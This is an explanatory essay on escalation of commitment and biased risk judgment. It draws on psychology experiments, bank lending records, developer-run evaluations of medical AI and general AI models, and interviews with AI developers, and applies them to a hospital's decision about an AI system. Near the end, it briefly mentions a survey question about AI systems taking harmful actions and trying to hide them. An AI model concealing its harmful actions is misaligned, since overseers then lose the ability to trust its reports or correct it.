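| Loss aversion | To avoid accepting a certain loss | Less persistence, if the new person ignores past spending | Little change |
| Career incentives | To avoid or delay blame | Less persistence | Less persistence |
| Prior preference | They still think the project is good | Little change | Little change |

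Preference may not explain all of Staw's results. If the responsible students simply liked their division more, they should also have given it much more money than the other students did after good news, but they didn't. People might give extra money to a division they like only when it seems to need help, but that is a guess. The researchers also measured preferences instead of assigning them, and choosing an option can make people like it more. Responsibility could therefore still be the original cause of the extra funding, by making people prefer the division they chose.

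This uncertainty makes little difference to a hospital replacing the committee's chair. A new chair who likes the system as much as the old chair did will probably make the same decision, whether the old chair came to like it before or after voting for it.

#### Searching for evidence and judging it

In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012, *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*) found that people responsible for a failing decision were no more likely than others to look for information that favoured reinvesting. A much-cited 1987 study had found that they were more likely to, but Schultze and colleagues identified a flaw in its materials and did not reproduce the result in a larger replication.

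The bias appeared when people judged the information. In the last two of the four experiments, participants who were responsible for the original decision evaluated the information in a way that favoured reinvestment, which partly explained why they invested more. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people can easily make sure they look at both sides, but have much less control over how they judge what they find. Earlier research indicates that people immediately pay more attention to conflicting information, so they notice more of its weaknesses.

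If this is right, a committee that sincerely wants to be open-minded and asks for every report of a missed patient may still judge those reports unfairly.

### When continuing is the right decision

Persistence is often sensible. Suppose the hospital's system is performing badly and the supplier offers a three-month repair that would cost the hospital $100,000 and has a 30% chance of success. If the repair works, the system will be worth $500,000, and if it doesn't, the hospital can drop the system. Trying the repair is worth 0.3 × $500,000 − $100,000 = $50,000 on average, even though it will probably fail.

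If the hospital drops the system now and can't easily get it back, it gives up the chance to find out whether it works. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. If the hospital keeps the system for this reason, someone who sees only that it is spending more money on a system that will probably fail might mistake the decision for escalation.

But an option to stop is valuable only if people use it. Suppose that after a failed repair the committee would explain away the result and keep the system for another year, losing a further $300,000. The average result would be 0.3 × $500,000 − 0.7 × $300,000 − $100,000, a loss of $160,000. The calculation also leaves out harm to patients. If the expected harm to them during the repair is valued at more than $50,000, the hospital should stop now, even if the committee would reliably stop after a failed repair.

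Early results can also be misleading. *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* describes an experiment in which people invested in a stock that eventually produced only losses. Those who had earlier seen an irregular mixture of losses and returns kept investing and increased their investments, while those who had seen a regular pattern, or returns every time, did not.

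Learning to persist through losses seems reasonable, because a run of losses is weaker evidence of a permanent change for someone who has seen earlier runs end. But it also makes people slowest to recognise failure in systems that have always failed irregularly. An AI system that occasionally misses a patient for no obvious reason is likely to be such a system.

Staw's experiment can't show how much money the failing division deserved. Schultze and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't define the correct amount in this kind of task, so they compare people who were responsible for the original decision with people who weren't, and treat the second group as roughly impartial. Random assignment means both groups have the same facts, so option value can't explain the gap between them. But the responsible group might still be closer to the right amount, for example if the division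 needed investment to recover.

An experiment can show that people are persisting irrationally only if it states the future costs and benefits of continuing and of stopping, including any benefit of waiting, and makes stopping clearly better. To show that responsibility is the cause, it must also compare people who had the same evidence, the same initial opinion of the project and the same personal rewards. Few escalation experiments have done all of this.

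### Launching a product that fails

In the experiments closest to a deployment decision, managers decide whether to launch a product and then whether to withdraw it. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) found that senior executives had a strong tendency to continue with failing products. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of those executives continued, depending on the condition, although another figure in the paper implies only 34% in the control group. All 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop.

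The 2006 experiment used a similar case with 142 participants, about two-thirds of them full-time MBA students and the rest middle managers. They read about a company deciding whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved truck valve. An analyst's report predicted a profit and attributed 70% of the product's financial success to its market share.

Some participants decided whether to launch the valve. They expected a success to put them on a fast track to senior management, and they would run the product if they launched it. Others gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision. These participants then spent two years on a different project.

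Both groups later learned that the valve had won much less of the market than expected, because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The overall market had grown faster than expected, but this had a much smaller effect. The analyst's new forecast of the product's value was well below the guaranteed cash from selling the machinery. This ruled out most of the good reasons for waiting. The researchers excluded 12 people who had rejected the launch or had been too pessimistic to support it. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

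Participants who had made the launch decision had about 2.3 times the odds of continuing. When the researchers accounted for participants' current beliefs about the product's prospects, this difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that involvement in the first decision wasn't the main driver of escalation.

This conclusion seems too strong. The estimated odds ratio fell only from about 2.3 to 2.2. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.8 to 6. The experiment was too small to tell whether involvement has a large direct effect or none. Involvement also came with the promise of a promotion, so career incentives could explain any effect.

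#### How early beliefs distort later results

The experiment gives better evidence on how early optimism affects the way people interpret bad news. Participants who were initially more positive about the product as a whole judged its actual market share and market growth more favorably. General optimism still made a difference after the researchers controlled for the new data and for what each participant had expected of each factor.

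Participants also started giving more weight to factors that had turned out better than they expected and less to those that had turned out worse, although nothing in the new information justified the change.

The hospital's committee could do the same. Suppose it initially decides that accuracy should count for 70% of the system's overall score and time saved for 30%, and that it will drop the system if the score falls below 6 out of 10. A year later, the system gets 4 for accuracy and 9 for time saved, so its score is 5.5. If the members now feel that the two should count equally, the score rises to 6.5 and they keep the system, even though they accept that it did badly on accuracy.

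The participants also counted their initial optimism twice in their final opinions. They relied on their first overall impression and on their updated views of market share and growth, which that impression had already affected. Biyalogorsky and colleagues say that people struggle to recognise this kind of redundancy. A team could make the same mistake in a safety case if its general confidence in a system influences how it scores each test, and it then cites both the scores and that confidence.

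The participants reported their updated beliefs only after deciding whether to continue, so, as Schultze and colleagues note, it is unclear whether the biased beliefs led to the decision or the decision led to the biased beliefs. Biyalogorsky and colleagues looked for signs that involvement had triggered the second process and found none, but this doesn't rule it out for participants in general.

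The two teams' results also seem to conflict. Schultze and colleagues found more biased evaluation among people responsible for the first decision, while Biyalogorsky and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups in how they updated their beliefs. A preference for the chosen option could explain both results. Biyalogorsky and colleagues had removed people who were pessimistic about the valve, so both groups liked it. In the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people who weren't responsible had no general preference for the chosen option.

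### What reduces escalation

Boulding and colleagues tested five ways to help executives withdraw a failing product. Better information did not greatly reduce their bias toward keeping the product, which is what we would expect if the problem lies in how people judge evidence.

Stopping rules that executives wrote for themselves at launch helped only a little, and some executives ignored them. Rules that someone else had set in advance worked better, as did a new decision-maker. A person who wrote a rule may feel entitled to revise it, and can usually find a reason why the current case is an exception.

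Research on real IT projects suggests another reason people override such rules. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Keil, Mann and Rai, which found that escalation was best explained by a "completion effect", in which finishing the project replaces the original goal of making it worthwhile. A team that is close to finishing may see a rule based on financial returns, or on missed patients, as irrelevant.

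Another proposal for reducing escalation is to hold people accountable for how they make a decision rather than for its outcome. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw reported that people escalated less if they expected to justify how they had made a decision, and tended to escalate more if they expected to answer for its outcome. Later researchers followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. A second attempt, with more participants and stronger accountability, also found none. Making people explain their process may have other benefits, but the evidence that it reduces escalation is weak.

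Changing the decision-maker has somewhat better support, some of it from outside the laboratory. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found "conditional support" for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

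A replacement may also identify with the person who made the first decision. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) had 55 students take over an investment that another student had supposedly made. Half of them imagined what he had thought and felt, and the others tried to be objective. Given a further $10 million to invest, those who took his perspective put more of it into the failing division, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 54 students, taking a manager's perspective made people more generous to a poorly performing employee he had hired.

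The third experiment used 33 economics students, who presumably knew that past spending shouldn't affect a decision. Those who first wrote about working with other people invested more in their predecessor's failing choice than those who wrote about working alone. They also felt worse about themselves after seeing how his choice had turned out, which suggests they were partly justifying the choice as if it were their own.

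These experiments are small, and two of the three main results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), so they need replication. The concern is still plausible, because organisations often replace a decision-maker with a colleague from the same department, who has heard the predecessor's reasons many times and will have to work with that person afterwards.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project, which is stricter than requiring someone who had no part in the first decision. A doctor from another hospital might have no connection with the committee and nothing to gain from its choice, but she wouldn't qualify if she already admired the system because her own hospital uses it.

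## What company and clinical records show

Banks regularly change who is responsible for a loan and record what happens to the loan, so researchers can check whether newcomers admit problems that their predecessors did not. The records cover real decisions that professionals made over years. But banks don't replace people at random, so it is harder to tell why a judgment changed than it was in Staw's experiment.

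### New managers and bad loans

A bank that expects to lose money on a loan sets aside money, called a provision, to cover the loss. It writes the loan off once it no longer expects repayment. If executives are slow to admit that loans made during their tenure have failed, provisions and write-offs should rise after those executives leave.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) tested this prediction in *Escalation at the credit window*, using nine years of data from 132 California banks. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions for loan losses and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs didn't predict turnover, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from banks sacking executives after losses appeared in the accounts.

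The departed executives may have believed that the loans would recover, as the self-justification theory suggests, or they may have known the truth and hidden it. New executives have a reason to declare losses early, since they can blame their predecessors and will look good if a loan later recovers. A board might also learn privately about bad loans and replace an executive before the losses appear in the accounts.

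Data on how much the banks eventually recovered from the loans that new executives wrote off would help show whether the newcomers were too gloomy or the old executives had been too slow to write the loans off.

### When a bad rating triggers a review

Banks can also step in while the original decision-maker is still there. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending decisions under a system meant to limit escalation of commitment. When a borrower's condition worsened, the bank could monitor the people handling the loan more closely or give the decision to someone else, and both measures reduced escalation.

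Some lenders resisted downgrading borrowers' risk ratings when they faced an intervention, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers. McNamara and colleagues call this intervention avoidance. The system gave lenders a reason not to report that a loan had become riskier, even though it relied on them to do so.

The same thing could happen to an AI system's operators. Suppose 20 hospitals each have a serious fault in their risk-scoring system. Without outside review, the committees that run the systems would fix 6 of the faults. A new rule requires an outside review whenever a committee reports a serious fault, and 80% of the faults reviewed get fixed as a result. If every committee reports honestly, the hospitals fix 16 faults.

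Now suppose that half the committees call their fault minor to avoid the review. They are then reluctant to spend money on it, and only one in ten fixes it. The total number of fixes falls to 9, which is still better than with no rule. But if 15 of the 20 committees do this, the total is between 5 and 6, and the rule has made patients slightly less safe. An evaluation that covered only the reviewed hospitals would find an 80% success rate in every case.

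The share of people who avoid reviews therefore matters a lot, and it probably varies with how unpleasant the review is. A low number of reported faults is also weak evidence of safety where people face consequences for reporting them.

#### Rotation by the calendar

Loan officers at a bank in Argentina rated risk more honestly when a new decision-maker might take over. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses internal records from the part of a multinational bank that lent to small and medium-sized firms. Each officer managed the bank's relationship with several firms and rated each firm's risk every month from 1 (lowest) to 5, so a downgrade could reflect badly on the officer who made it. The bank recommended that officers spend no more than three years with a firm.

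The researchers compared the officers' ratings with the ratings that other banks gave the same firms. During the first two years of a relationship, officers grew more optimistic than the other banks, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. After adjusting for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 at the end of the second year. At the end of the third year, when the officers were about to rotate, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

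Ratings that the bank's computer produced from verifiable data showed no such pattern, so the firms themselves hadn't suddenly changed. Officers also became more accurate in relationships they ended up keeping, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve their accuracy.

This looks more like concealment than rationalization. An officer who sincerely believed that a borrower was sound would have no obvious reason to change that view just because rotation was approaching. Career incentives explain the timing better. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms, but the career damage was two to four times larger for officers whose successors exposed the bad news. Rotation had no effect on the ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less reason to worry about their reputations.

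Still, officers who expect someone to check their work may also examine the evidence more carefully, as participants did in Tetlock's experiments on accountability. The bank's records include the officers' ratings but not what they believed, so some of the early optimism could have been sincere.

The two studies are consistent if what matters is whether the person giving the rating controls when someone else steps in. A lender who faces an intervention after a downgrade can postpone it by keeping the rating good. An officer in Argentina couldn't postpone the three-year date this way, and a false rating only gave the successor an error to find. This suggests that, for the hospital, a review every January would discourage honest reports less than one that begins when the committee admits a serious fault.

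#### Separate approval and financial interest

Another way to keep lenders from deciding which loans get extra review is to base that decision on facts that don't depend on their opinion. Berg, an economist at Bonn University, studied a bank that required its risk management department to approve any loan that looked risky based on such facts. The bank used a sharp threshold and changed it during the period, so Berg could compare similar loans with and without the extra approval. The department's involvement cut default rates by more than half.

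That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the loan officers were biased, because a second check can catch honest mistakes too. The default rate also leaves out the sound loans that a stricter bank turns away. Similarly, a hospital that rejected every AI system would have no AI failures but would lose whatever benefits the systems offered.

Assessors who had no part in the original decision can still have a motive to underrate risk. Credit rating agencies don't make the loans they assess, but their clients pay more to borrow after a downgrade. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that when this extra cost was one standard deviation higher, the quarterly chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction equal to 26% of the average rate. An outside assessor who depends on an AI developer for future work could face similar pressure.

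Money can affect what people believe as well as what they report. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) ran experiments that varied how experienced commercial loan officers were paid for their lending decisions. Officers rated loans as significantly less risky under the more permissive pay schemes than under pay for performance. The researchers interpret this as distorted judgment, and the effect doesn't depend on the officers having an earlier decision to defend.

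### Developers' tests of their own tools

Researchers have also compared the results people get when they test their own tools with the results outsiders get. One of the most thorough comparisons concerns instruments that psychiatrists and prison staff use to assess whether someone will commit violence or another crime. In 2013 Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Seena Fazel combined 83 studies of nine such instruments, covering about 30,000 people.

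The diagnostic odds ratio measures accuracy as the odds that an instrument flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 in studies whose authors included one of the instrument's designers, and 3.08 in the others. If an instrument flags 70% of future offenders, a ratio of 6.22 means it also flags about 27% of the people who don't go on to offend, and a ratio of 3.08 means it flags about 43% of them.

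The gap is less certain than it looks. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' studies. The main analysis counted people at moderate risk as flagged, and when the researchers counted only those at high risk, they found no clear gap. When they adjusted for offence type, age and ethnicity, the gap was of borderline significance (p = 0.08).

One earlier review found that designers reported better results. Two others found no such effect, but designers of some of the instruments had written one of those reviews and supervised the other. Singh, Grann and Fazel also found 25 studies with a designer or translator of the instrument among the authors, and none disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

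#### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known dispute of this kind in medical AI concerns a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within hours or days. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually measure such a model's accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan tested the model on the university's own patients and got 0.63.

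One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, although this seems like a clear case of a developer overrating its product. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

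The choice of sepsis definition can substantially change a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of Epic's model by applying three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. That is a range of 0.09, compared with the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's and Michigan's results. A developer can choose a favourable definition without reporting any false numbers, and may sincerely believe it is the right one.

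Results from external tests of the first model also varied, with values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). That range is wider than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results, so a single external test is a poor guide to how a tool will perform elsewhere.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC in the four systems was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the developer's figures were about right or slightly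 low.

A model with a fair AUROC can still seem safer than it is. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Even an outside test can depend on the developer's view of what counts as a fair test. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of the patients with sepsis, depending on the health system.

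More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, although the second did better at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Some organisations still using the first version may be committed to a system they chose years ago, and others may lack the staff or data to tune the new one. The number of users doesn't show which reason applies.

#### Other medical AI

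*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers AI tools that detect age-related macular degeneration, a common eye disease, from photographs. The tools did better in studies that involved the vendor, but the differences were not statistically significant. In those studies, the tools wrongly flagged about 4% of people who did not need referral for the disease, compared with 12% in other studies (p = 0.07). They caught 93% of people who did need referral, compared with 89% (p = 0.21).

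*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that AI tools caught 94% of fractures in industry-funded studies and 89% in other studies. But the tools also raised more false alarms in the funded studies, 14% compared with 10%. Using a more sensitive setting in the funded studies would produce this pattern. Only four of the funded studies reported these figures, so chance could easily explain the difference.

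Independent studies are often missing. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercial AI products for analysing eye images and found 131 studies of them, only 38% of which were independent of the manufacturer. Seven products had no peer-reviewed evidence. Without an independent study, a reader can't tell whether the manufacturer's figure is too high.

### Other explanations for the gaps

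Rationalization could have contributed to each of these gaps, for instance if developers sincerely believed a favourable test was the fairest one. But there are at least four other explanations.

| Gap | Different populations | Better use by the makers | Selective publication | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence-risk instruments | Designers may study people like those they built the instrument for | Designers may train assessors better, though recorded training didn't explain the gap | Designers may leave poor results unpublished | Designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony |
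| Epic's first sepsis model | Hospitals had different patients, and the two sides defined sepsis differently | Epic may know better how to set up the software | Epic could choose which sites to report | Epic sells the software |
| Eye-disease AI | Vendors may test on clearer images or simpler cases | Vendors' staff may take better photographs | Vendors may publish only their successes | Good results help sales |
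| Fracture-detection AI | Funded studies may include more obvious fractures | Funded teams may choose a more suitable setting | Funders may hold back weak results | Good results help sales |

Developers may get better results from a tool because they are more skilled at using it, which isn't necessarily a bias. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a 2026 review of AI for fungal skin infections, points out that when developers prepare the specimens and interpret the output themselves, a study measures the tool at its "expert-user ceiling". The result may be correct for experts, but ordinary clinicians make more errors with the tool. A hospital that relied on the developer's figure would therefore underestimate its own risk, even though the developer had measured accurately and reported everything.

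Researchers would need to give developers and outsiders the same patients, definition of disease and operating instructions, and publish every result, to isolate the effect of who runs the test. They would also have to assign the financial stakes separately from the authorship. A laboratory experiment can do this, as Cole and colleagues did with pay, but it can't show how often such gaps occur in practice or how large they become when a company has spent years on a product. Hospital and bank records can show both, and they also contain the eventual outcomes, which most laboratory studies lack. These records can show that a risk rating was wrong, but they rarely show whether the person who gave it believed it.

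### Tests of general-purpose AI models

The evidence on general-purpose models is thinner, partly because developers and outsiders seldom report the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs (a benchmark is a standard test), only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

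Two organisations can get different scores for the same model by wording the prompts differently or giving the model more time, so such disagreements don't show that developers favour their own models. A reader needs to know the settings to find the cause. Reuel and colleagues compared reports from developers and outsiders on the same tests, and found that developers had filled in none of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, while outsiders had filled in 16.6%.

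Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could get third-party evaluations more easily than most other developers. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on such models included one. In 22 of the 40 reports, the developers copied at least some of their rivals' scores from other reports. If they tuned the settings for their own model and copied a rival's score from a less favourable test, their model would look better even if no score was made up.

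Developers and outsiders also tend to study different questions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 evaluation sources that appeared after a model's release. Third parties alone produced 211 of these, and developers alone produced only 17. There are therefore many outside evaluations of social impacts, but few from developers to compare them with.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has assessed its own safety in a way that outsiders can check more easily. The company has reported that its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes over more than 100 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo publishes crash and mileage data, and US regulators have separately required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. An outsider who distrusts Waymo's comparison can therefore recount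 the crashes and compare them with a different group of human drivers.

The choice of which human drivers to compare with Waymo's cars leaves the most room for motivated reasoning. Human crash rates vary with the road, the city and the time of day, and people don't report every minor crash to the police, so analysts must make adjustments that could favour either side. But even if Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate were twice the true rate, its cars would still have about 60% fewer injury crashes. The advantage would disappear only if the estimate were about five times too high.

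The same data are much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads a little more than once per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only one or two deaths over a similar distance. A number that small could double or fall to zero by chance.

A crash record also leaves out near misses. If several driverless cars enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction and stop just short of the workers, the count of injury crashes does not change, however serious a warning the event is.

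## What AI builders and users say about risk

Bank and hospital records rarely show what people believe, but researchers can ask about it in interviews and surveys. They can also follow a project and observe how its staff talk about problems, though people may still hide their doubts in either case.

### Developers of AI agents

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All of them built agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and take several steps towards a goal with little supervision. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product. They then took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the team's controls.

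The developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success. When they explained their rankings, 14 of the 35 mentioned how well the agent did its tasks, 13 mentioned whether people would use it, and 12 mentioned failures in live use. They didn't treat job losses or users' privacy as central concerns, although both were among the public's biggest worries about AI in an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries.

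Of the 35 developers, 22 said safeguards added to engineering costs, 12 said safeguards could make the agent perform worse, and 10 said safeguards competed with business priorities. Fifteen described risks that came from another team's component or seemed outside their own responsibility. One of them, a self-described "tech guy", said regulation was "not really my concern".

A developer might think a risk is serious and still leave it alone because another team owns the faulty component. A company could therefore neglect a risk that all its developers see clearly, and making them more objective wouldn't help.

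Fourteen developers ranked risks lower when they trusted the models and tools in their system. One said the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models", meaning they no longer make things up. That confidence may have come from testing the models, or from having chosen them, which would be closer to rationalization.

Other answers suggest the opposite. Developers gave higher priority to some risks because nobody fully understood how to reduce them. Akerlof and Dickens's model predicts the reverse, because in it a worker who can't get protection has the most reason to deny the danger. Many developers were also frank about their own safeguards. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, partly because many of the controls were AI models too. One called a disclaimer about possible errors "a crappy solution", and another said that the rules for an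 agent were "not really constraints".

Typical developers may be less aware of risks than this group, because Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on reducing them. The researchers also didn't ask outsiders to rank the same risks, so the interviews can't show whether the developers underrated any risk.

### A Finnish tool that survived its failures

In *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) summarize their research on a generative AI tool that a Finnish public body was developing to help claims specialists make decisions. Supporters promised faster and more consistent decisions, lower costs, less mental strain for the specialists and fairer treatment of citizens. The tool repeatedly fell short of these promises and doubts about its reliability grew, but the public body continued the experiments.

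Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications for carrying on. Some relied on what the tool might one day do, while others presented speed, boldness and experimentation as good in themselves. The most persuasive combined efficiency, employee well-being and fairness to citizens. Such a combination is hard to refute because someone who shows that the tool saves no time still has to answer the claims about well-being and fairness.

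As the promises proved hard to keep, attention moved from the tool's output to staff's prompts and training, document formats and the organisation's "AI readiness". Staff may have used the tool badly, but if they are blamed for every failure, no failure can count as evidence against the tool.

People also expected that better language models would eventually fix the tool. This was reasonable at first, because models were improving quickly, but it proved wrong several times. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that some future model could fix its tool, and that if so, each new model has a 50% chance of fixing it. The first upgrade then has a 25% chance of success. If three upgrades fail, the chance that any model will fix the tool drops to about 11%, and the chance that the next one will is below 6%. The team could justify a fourth upgrade if the new model were much better than the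 earlier ones, but not by repeating the original argument.

Nobody could easily explain why the tool failed, which also made it hard to say what result should end the project. The staff came to treat failure as a normal part of innovation. This resembles normalization of deviance, although the staff accepted poor results and not just warning signs.

The study describes what people said and did, so it can't distinguish rationalization from concealment. Most of the justifications were also about the tool's benefits rather than its dangers, though an unreliable tool could harm the people whose claims it helps to decide.

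### How developers describe their own models

Developers also write about risks in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on sites such as Hugging Face, where companies and individuals publish models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template's request for details in place. So about 2% of all the cards described any risk.

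A hospital looking for a developer's view of a model's risks will usually find nothing on the model card. An empty risk section doesn't show that the developer thinks the model is safe, because someone sharing a small experimental model may not bother to fill it in.

The developers who did describe risks compare fairly well with outside researchers. Rao and colleagues compared the types of risk on the cards with those in a large collection of academic work and with 869 incidents in a public database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, safety failures and the limits of their models, and these accounted for over half of the recorded harms. Academic researchers paid more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents.

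Neither group said much about malicious use or misinformation, although both risks were common in the database. Developers may find it easier to see how a model can fail than what people will do with it. But academic researchers also said little about these risks, so commitment to a product is unlikely to be the main cause.

The comparison doesn't show that the developers are the better judges. The database relies on media reports, and journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's offensive answer than a gradual loss of human control. The comparison also covers only types of risk, so a developer could name the right danger and still greatly underrate its probability.

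### Programmers who misjudged a tool

Operators may come to depend on a system they didn't build. Few studies of AI have asked the same operators about risk before and after they adopted a tool, which would help to show whether adoption changed their views or whether people who already held those views were more likely to adopt it. The closest evidence comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, but it concerns a tool's usefulness rather than its danger.

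In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

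The programmers therefore misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, even after using the tools on their own work. Commitment during the study doesn't explain the error, because they were too optimistic before it began and slightly less so afterwards. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, so they were even further off than the programmers.

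Missing feedback is a more likely problem, and it could also mislead the nurse. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without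 AI.

Dependence on a tool creates a selection effect. The people who rely on it most are the least willing to join an experiment that takes it away, so the experiment leaves out the people who are most important to study. The hospital would face a similar problem if it tried to bring back manual checks on half its wards. Running the comparison would have been much easier before the nurses came to rely on the scores.

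In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Of the seven people with the most extreme answers, two had public work that the researchers could check, and both seemed to have overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email responded, so the sample may not be typical.

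METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking they adjusted their answers because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have adjusted too far or do different work. If the first explanation is right, evidence of people's past errors can make them more cautious about their own impressions. That would help companies that survey their staff about AI, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did to help rule out a dangerous capability.

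METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their predictions came true. The survey also asked about times when an AI had taken a harmful action and tried to hide it, but the researchers haven't yet analyzed those answers. Repeating that question could show whether people report fewer problems as they come to depend on AI, although a drop might also mean the systems had improved.

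### Public warnings from insiders

Many leaders and employees of AI companies say that AI is dangerous, so commitment to AI does not always make people play down its dangers. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, reported by Time, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic insiders publicly warned in September 2026 that AI could end humanity this decade.

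The broadest warning comes from AI company employees in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that appeared on 28 July 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The employees describe a "real risk" that AI progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

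By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. These executives and scientists have committed their careers, and often their wealth, to AI, so it is hard to argue that commitment prevents insiders from seeing danger.

But the letter doesn't show what most insiders think. Mowshowitz quotes a first-day count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. One possible reason for Anthropic's higher share is that people who worry about AI prefer to work there. Those who didn't sign may think AI is safe, dislike open letters or fear for their jobs. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026)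 saved as *Pacing the Frontier*.

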